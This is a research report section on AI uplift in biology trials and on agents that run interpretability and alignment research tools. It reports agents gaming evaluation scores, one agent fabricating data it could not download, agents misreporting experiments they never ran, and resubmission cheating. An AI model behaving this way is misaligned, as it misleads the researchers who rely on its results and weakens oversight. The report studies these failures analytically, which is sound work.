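Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet but not AI. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while the experts scored 22%. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The short time limit may have held the experts back, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, which most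 beginners lack.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, an AI working alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. If a person's questions and choices lower the score, a beginner might do better by handing the whole task to an AI agent, as long as the task can be done on a computer.

AI didn't help on one task. Novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the paper. The task had other problems too, including a missing part of the instructions and models that refused to answer. But if their explanation is right, AI helps people most where good documentation is missing. Loom was hard to set up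 in large part because it had no manual, and that kind of difficulty would then offer the least protection.

AI companies also try to stop their models from helping with dangerous biology, but nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with those safeguards. Companies don't have this worry about interpretability libraries, and explaining such a library is an ordinary use of models they sell partly as programming assistants.

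The Active Site trial and this study used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference in their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it doesn't help them as much in the laboratory. AI research happens on computers, so the larger uplift is probably the better guide to how much AI would help someone learn a safety tool.

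Even when a task is done on a computer, AI doesn't always help unskilled users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which people used language models to identify the condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. The models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The researchers attributed this failure to how people and models interacted, and standard tests of the models' medical knowledge did not predict it. A member of the public may leave out an important symptom or misread the answer. People need to know something about a subject to get expert help from a model, which is a more serious obstacle for a beginner than for an engineer asking about code.

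### Wrong advice and newer models

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial and found that some of the laboratory failures had begun during planning on the computer. In the task with the DNA pieces, participants first had to choose which pieces to use and how to join them, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis had made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 participants it counted as having asked for the right materials went on to succeed.

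But many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials, both right and wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues can't say whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. Still, the models had often given wrong advice at a step where they should have been most useful.

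The contrast between laboratory and computer work is therefore less clear than the headline results suggest. Uplift was low partly because the mid-2025 models lacked some knowledge, and newer models can fix that without users improving their manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

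Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio think people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise a common fault, takes weeks to months. Learning to work out what has gone wrong when no document covers the problem takes years. These are estimates by experienced scientists, who, like the weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. The ranking still suggests which difficulties of using a safety tool will last. Installing an interpretability library and running its examples are at the easy end, and AI can already help with both. Deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery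 or an artefact is nearer the hard end.

The models used in these trials are now well behind the newest ones. Claude Opus 4 and o3 were among the best available in mid-2025, and o1 was older still. Newer studies have mostly tested plans on paper. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), non-experts planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some participants worked with a model from the start, some had only public sources, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. Their grades confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons, although the instructions for other weapons were also sometimes as good as an expert's.

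The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller trial before releasing its Beam model. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3, to write a plan, and neither model offered them material uplift. The trial had so few participants, one of them an extreme outlier, that it could hardly have ruled out uplift. In November 2026, Reflection had no laboratory results to report but was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

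Good trials take too long to keep up with new models. Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers on the Active Site trial, wrote for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti wants a new trial about every six months, but even at that pace, the results would be about models that many people had already replaced.

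### AI help in ordinary jobs

Workplace studies cover many more people than the laboratory trials and show the effects of using AI for months. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The company gave workers the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

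Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most. The best and most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond inferred that the assistant was passing on skilled workers' practices. It had learned from recordings of past conversations, including which ones had gone well, and less skilled workers began to write more like their skilled colleagues after they started using it. They also kept some of their improvement when the software was down, so they had apparently learned something and weren't just copying. If the inference is right, AI can transfer at least some tacit knowledge without skilled people having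 to write it down, as long as they leave enough examples behind.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested a related idea in an online experiment with a final sample of 456 people. Participants read exchanges between a maths tutor and a student, each ending with a mistake by the student. Some also received a language model's written account of expert tutors' tacit knowledge, some received people's best attempt at such an account, and others received neither. The paper concluded that language models can explain experts better than experts can explain themselves.

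A safety tool with thirty users produces far fewer examples to learn from than a busy support centre. Janus's skill in steering GPT-3 would be hard to learn from examples unless Janus had recorded which branches worked, and Kees and Janus were worried about that kind of record. TransformerLens and Inspect, however, have thousands of lines of public code and worked examples.

Programming is closer to AI research than customer support is, and there AI has increased the amount of coding more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra coding may have improved the releases,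 and some probably never reached users. Releasing software also requires people to decide what to build, check that it works and get others to agree to it.

The same thing could happen with a safety tool. With an AI's help, an engineer could get an interpretability library running within an hour, and might then produce far more charts of a network's internals than before without learning much that improves the model. This would limit spillover into capabilities work, but it would limit the tool's usefulness to safety researchers in the same way, so it wouldn't make the tool favor safety work over capabilities work.

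### Novices and near-experts

Critics of the biology trials say that novices are the wrong people to test. They argue that people with training need far less help than beginners to become dangerous, so AI will make experts more dangerous first. By the time a trial finds that beginners can do the work, more skilled people will have been able to do it for a while.

In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, by contrast, experts gained least. Customer support workers deal with many similar problems, and the assistant had learned its answers from the best workers, so its answers contained little that was new to them. Research problems are less alike. A researcher who knows the field can ask a model a precise question and see when the answer is wrong, which many of the novices in the Active Site trial could not do.

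The direct evidence on experts is thin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises a 2024 OpenAI evaluation in which 100 people, half of them experts and half students, worked on biological questions with GPT-4 or with the internet alone. It reports that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The larger gain for experts fits the critics' argument, but the difference could be chance. The same review also describes CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helps plan gene editing. Junior researchers with some training have used it to carry out successful physical experiments.

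Righetti agrees that trials with experts are needed, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and there's no agreed way to score success at research nobody has done before.

The question is easier for safety tools than for weapons because the people of concern are not beginners. A capabilities researcher who picks up an interpretability library already has most of the background needed to use it. The closest match in the biology studies is probably the group in Zhang and colleagues' study who could program but knew little biology. Their average score on one programming task rose from 17% to 78%. A capabilities researcher would start with more relevant knowledge than they did and could check the AI's advice by running the code.

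A skilled capabilities researcher might gain less from AI than a novice, as the best support workers did. But the most likely reason is that the researcher could have learned the tool quickly without AI, so the tool's difficulty would still do little to keep it out of capabilities work.

The adoption model allows a rough estimate of the effect. The support workers with AI took two months to reach a level that otherwise took more than six, so suppose that AI cuts the time to learn a tool to a third, from 200 hours to about 67. In the earlier example, about 830 safety researchers would learn the tool instead of 500, and 13,300 capabilities researchers instead of none. Selectivity would fall from unlimited to 1.25. Answering customers is not much like studying neural networks, so the true saving could be smaller or larger. But even a cut from 200 hours to 150 would make the tool worth learning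 for 5,000 capabilities researchers.

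## Tests of AI agents that run specialist research tools

The participants in the biology trials had to do the work themselves, however good the AI's advice was. An AI agent can install a program, run it and report the result, so the person who wants the result may never learn to use the program.

A language model can make a difficult tool easier to use by explaining it, as Claude does for Willison, but the user still has to run the tool. The model can also translate ordinary questions typed into a chat window into the tool's commands, so the user has to know what to ask but not how to program. Or the model can work as an agent that decides what to run, writes the code and interprets the output. The user then only has to set a goal and decide whether to believe the answer.

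### A chat window for interpretability software

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users work with four modules through a chat window. One runs TransformerLens, one draws pictures of attention, one measures bias, and one looks up answers in the research literature. The team built it for the demonstration track of AAAI 2026, a large AI conference.

In the paper's example, a user uploads a copy of Llama 2 and asks how the model attends to the word "she" in a sentence. A language model called the orchestrator rewrites the request, and a router picks the module whose description is closest to it in meaning, in this case TransformerLens. The user hasn't supplied a sentence to analyze, so the orchestrator writes "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." TransformerLens then calculates how strongly each token attends to the others, and the user gets an interactive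 picture with an explanation in plain English. If the user then asks whether the model has a gender bias, the router switches to the bias module, which runs the model on standard prompts and scores its answers.

This takes no programming, and the project was meant to lower the technical barrier. But Prasai and colleagues describe no trial with users, who would also need to know how to interpret the results. A newcomer who sees strong attention from "she" to "Maria" may conclude that this attention produces the model's answer about who needed the book. An experienced researcher would want to disrupt that attention and see whether the answer changes. The system also covers only a few tools so far. It can run entirely on the user's own computers, so an AI company could use it on a model it hasn't released.

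*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez at Oxford, describes a system that would let users change a model as well as question it. In the main example, a doctor asks a diagnostic model why it suspects iron deficiency and says that the reason doesn't apply to this patient. An agent then finds the parts of the model responsible, chooses a way to edit them, makes the change permanent and checks for side effects. The doctor never needs to know how the model works. Although the system is still a proposal, it shows how little separates safety work from capabilities work once the interface is easy to use, since a tool that lets experts correct a model's mistakes also makes the model better at its job.

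### An agent that operates TransformerLens

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents explain circuits, which normally takes a trained researcher. A circuit is a group of components inside a transformer, such as attention heads and MLPs, that together carry out a task. Software can already find many circuits automatically, but people still mostly work out by hand what each component does. Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives a circuit and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and has to explain the components and the task.

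HyVE is an agent that examines a model one component at a time. One of its test models reads a string of letters and reports, after each letter, what fraction so far have been "x". For the string c, x, a, the model reports 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE first *observes* a component by writing a plan and some Python code and running the code through TransformerLens. It finds, for example, that the component's output has a different size on x than on other letters. It then *hypothesises* that the component detects x. To *validate* this, it swaps the component's activations between an x and another letter. If the fractions change as if the letters themselves had been swapped, HyVE keeps the hypothesis. If not, it proposes another, up to a limit of three. At the end, it gives each component one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects something, and describes the model's whole task.

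The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components. Khan and colleagues knew the right answers because other researchers had built the models by converting short programs into transformers, then retraining the transformers to look more natural. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

| Language model | Component labels correct | Task descriptions correct | Code that ran without error |
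|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The label results are the least impressive, because an agent that gave every component the most common label would get 44% right. The task descriptions are harder to guess, and the three stronger models got most of them right.

Those three rarely went wrong in forming hypotheses. In a sample that people checked by hand, all but one of their hypotheses followed fully from what they had observed. They had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Many of the errors were ones that human beginners also make, such as mixing up the dimensions of an array or misusing a TransformerLens function. Khan and colleagues think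 that simpler helper functions would prevent some of them, so changes that make a tool easier for people to use would also make it easier for agents.

They also tried HyVE on a real model, Llama-3-8B, with a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. This was harder because some components look important, but changing them makes no difference. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had described the benchmark's tasks best, got seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that only correlate with the answer for causes of it. Ten components is a very small sample, but choosing an agent by its benchmark score would have meant choosing the one that did worst here.

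Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same language model, but it reached its descriptions in three ways that a reader could not have distinguished from the answers alone. It tested its explanation by interfering with the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in four worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

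### Remembered answers and misleading scores

Agents can also get the right answer because it was in their training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the circuits from six published analyses. It ran about 14 experiments per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about one famous circuit, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. For another circuit, it could guess something close to the published explanation without running an experiment.

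To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they spoiled its evidence. They replaced each experimental result with

(1 − *α*) × the real result + *α* × a scrambled copy

and raised *α* from 0 to 1. Once *α* passed 0.7, the agent's accuracy on the famous circuit fell sharply, so it had not merely been reciting. At lower values it hardly fell, either because the pattern was still visible through the noise or because the agent was filling it in from memory.

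The published explanations weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published explanation would have lost marks.

Given these findings, results for well-known tools are a poor guide to results for obscure ones. Current models were probably trained on a lot of TransformerLens code and many discussions of its problems. Their training data would not cover a new tool with thirty users and no manual, so they would have to learn it from the code and their own failed attempts.

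Parkhamchuk and Payne studied a simpler kind of automation. Delphi, a widely used library, gives a language model some texts that activate a feature and prompts it to describe what they have in common. The researchers checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features in one of Google's small open models and judged that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Seven described the text that activates the feature, even though the feature actually predicts what comes next. Three were hard to understand, and two were simply wrong.

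They then built an agent that could test its explanations by writing new texts and changing the feature's strength. On 27 features it scored 81.6%, against 83.8% for Delphi and 67.6% for human experts using a similar set of tools. The score mainly measures how well another language model can use an explanation to predict when the feature is active, and careful qualifications lower it. For example, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one part of the test, while a fuller human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The agent learned to optimize for the score. In one run it stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain two percentage points. It also rarely used the tool that could show what a feature does to the model's output, because the score didn't take that into account.

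Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report a more favourable result in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Their agent takes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", finds candidates and refines an explanation of each. They present it as usable by experts and non-experts alike. A refined explanation ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. These figures are weak evidence that refinement helped, because the original was ranked against explanations from four rounds of refinement, and one of those four would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The agent's ability to find features from a plain request matters more here, because finding them used to require knowing where to look.

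The newest test of this ability uses much stronger models. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or a tax filing, and asked them to find the one feature out of 131,072 that best represents it. The agents wrote their own test texts, measured which features responded, and submitted a choice. The evaluators then checked whether the feature was among the most active on the concept, whether it responded little to similar texts, and whether strengthening it pushed the model's writing toward the concept.

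The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents nearly matched the experts at separating a concept from similar texts, with a best score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at choosing features that change what the model writes, where the best score was 31.5 against 57.8. The agents often misread their own measurements. But their ranking closely followed a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.8. If that pattern holds, agents will get better at operating interpretability tools as companies build better models, even if nobody works on the tools.

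### Checking an agent's research

In 2025, after months of using agents, the interpretability company Goodfire published an account of the experience. In one trial, its researchers gave a model trained on DNA, a set of the model's features and the genome of a common bacterium to their agent, Scribe, and asked it to find something interesting. Scribe found a feature that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's researchers had already reported this feature. Other agents steered an image generator from frowns toward smiles and looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 produce the digits of pi.

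The agents could run real experiments, but they were bad at interpreting the results. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, they lacked the "tacit expertise" that researchers use to judge when to give up and when a result is too good to be true. One agent that couldn't download a dataset made up the data for its chart. Others presented a mediocre result as meaningful, or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. A coding agent can check its changes by running the program's tests, but a research agent usually has no equivalent. People had to check the results instead, so their checking became the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire could use.

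Goodfire also found that agents work best with well-written, well-documented software. Leaving out the documentation can therefore still slow an agent down, but this is a weak defence. It slows safety researchers' agents just as much, and one agent that has worked out how to use the code can write the missing documentation for all the others. Goodfire's agents most lacked information that was harder to supply, much of it in old chat threads and in colleagues' memories of ideas that had already failed. A company that copied a safety team's software would not get this information with it.

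In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago called mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power and the claims can be tested causally. Tan thought the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In some cases, an agent said it had removed a component to see what would happen, but its code had not removed it.

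In *The Story is Not the Science*, Tan, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews research projects. It reads a project's report, reruns its code and tests its findings on new examples. They used it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and ten by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had inconsistent claims or methods. The criteria were strict, since one failed item was enough, but the human projects also had broken code.

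Human reviewers, who took an average of 2.2 hours per project, found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others that the reviewers had missed. Its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could read the report and the code but not run anything, or could read only the report. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and outsiders might have agreed with the agent less. The study suggests that agents can also take over part of the checking. They are best at establishing whether the code runs and does what the report says, but that doesn't show whether the conclusion is true or important. Chenhao Tan also pointed out that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent.

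### When a program can check the answer

Agents have done far better where software can check their work. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Proofs written for people skip obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every step and can build only on mathematics already written in Lean. This makes Lean a very demanding research tool. Mathematicians expected a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, and one of them held a five-year grant to produce it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

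In 2026 dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that the only mathematical input from people was an occasional instruction from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about which part to do next. The agents had failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for results that others have already proved.

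The agents did this without anyone making Lean easier to use, and Peng didn't have to read 13 million lines to trust the result, because Lean had checked them. If difficulty of use could keep agents away from a tool, it should have kept them away from Lean. Lean's strictness actually helped the agents, because Lean flagged wrong steps immediately.

Some alignment problems can be set up in a similar way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success as the share of the gap that a method closes:

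performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best ideas to Anthropic's production training, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

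In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents invented training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including flattery, deception and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. Each method got about 30 minutes on a single H200, a high-end AI chip. For all ten failures, the agents found a method that also worked on a test they had not seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers submitted one idea without seeing any results. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

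Automatic monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

The agents in this study raised a model's scores on a set of tests. Chen and colleagues published the code, and little in the procedure seems to depend on the tests being about safety. A capabilities team could probably substitute tests of coding or mathematics. The entire research method would then spill over into capabilities work, and the agents could do most of the adaptation themselves.

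### The friction that remains

In the adoption model, *c* was the time a person needs to learn a tool. A capable agent removes much of that time, but the person still needs time to explain what they want and judge the results. Learning to judge results can take long practice. Goodfire's researchers could recognise a result that was too good to be true because they had seen many such results. An engineer who had never worked on interpretability might have believed it.

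People also still matter when no test exists yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people remain pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at locating where another agent has gamed a score. Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from human ideas, but people had already chosen the failures and the tests for those agents.

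Researchers who use agents still need access to a model's internals. Anyone can download Llama or Gemma and examine their internals, but the companies with the strongest models keep theirs private. An outside safety researcher can't study the internals of those models even with an excellent agent, while a capabilities researcher at the company may be able to. At present, these restrictions often favour the capabilities researchers whom the tools' difficulty was supposed to keep out.

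They also have an advantage in computing power. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Their dictionary had about 16,000 features for one layer of a small model, so explaining every feature would cost roughly $6,000 to $28,000. Large models have many more layers, and researchers often use much larger dictionaries. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion tokens of output from an internal Anthropic model. Individuals can still afford smaller projects. Anthropic researchers had agents write a Lean proof of another well-known theorem, about sums of three primes, in three days on three personal subscriptions.

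### Who gains more from agents

An agent that makes every tool easy to operate helps most with research that consists mainly of operating tools. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) distinguish *crisp* tasks, where people can verify success, from *fuzzy* ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. They argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research. A capabilities team trains a model, runs a benchmark, changes the training and runs the benchmark again. An alignment team wants to know whether a very capable model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but can't safely deploy the model to find out. It has to study honesty tests, smaller models and internal signals instead, and then judge how strong that evidence is.

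The effect of this difference is easy to calculate. If running experiments takes up a share *f* of a project and agents do that part *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose that agents run experiments ten times faster. A capabilities project that spends 90% of its time running experiments and 10% judging them becomes 5.3 times faster. A safety project that splits its time equally between the two becomes only 1.8 times faster. The amount of alignment research done before the deadline would then fall to about a third of what it would have been, by the calculation at the start of the report. The shares are invented, but agents would favour capabilities work whenever judging takes up a larger share of safety work than of capabilities work.

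The main counterargument is that safety researchers have been short of people to run their experiments. Anthropic's Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If a safety team has so few engineers that it spends 95% of its time getting experiments to run, agents make it 6.9 times faster, a larger gain than the capabilities project gets.

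The same number of agents would also add proportionally more to safety research, because the field is smaller. If the hypothetical communities of 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers each received 1,000 agents as productive as a person, safety work would double and capabilities work would grow by 5%. But agents run on chips, and the companies that own most of the chips decide what the agents work on. If they divided the agents in proportion to the size of each community, both kinds of work would grow by the same percentage.

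The counterargument is strongest for safety work whose results can be scored. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, versus $150 for the human researchers, and a small safety group could use them to reduce flattery or deception in an open model. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to show up only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each test slow. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

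For fuzzy work, faster agents may even do harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people train agents to produce research that looks right to a reviewer, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. A capabilities team usually discovers a wrong result when its next model scores badly, but a safety team could collect a lot of convincing evidence that is mistaken and approve a dangerous model because of it.
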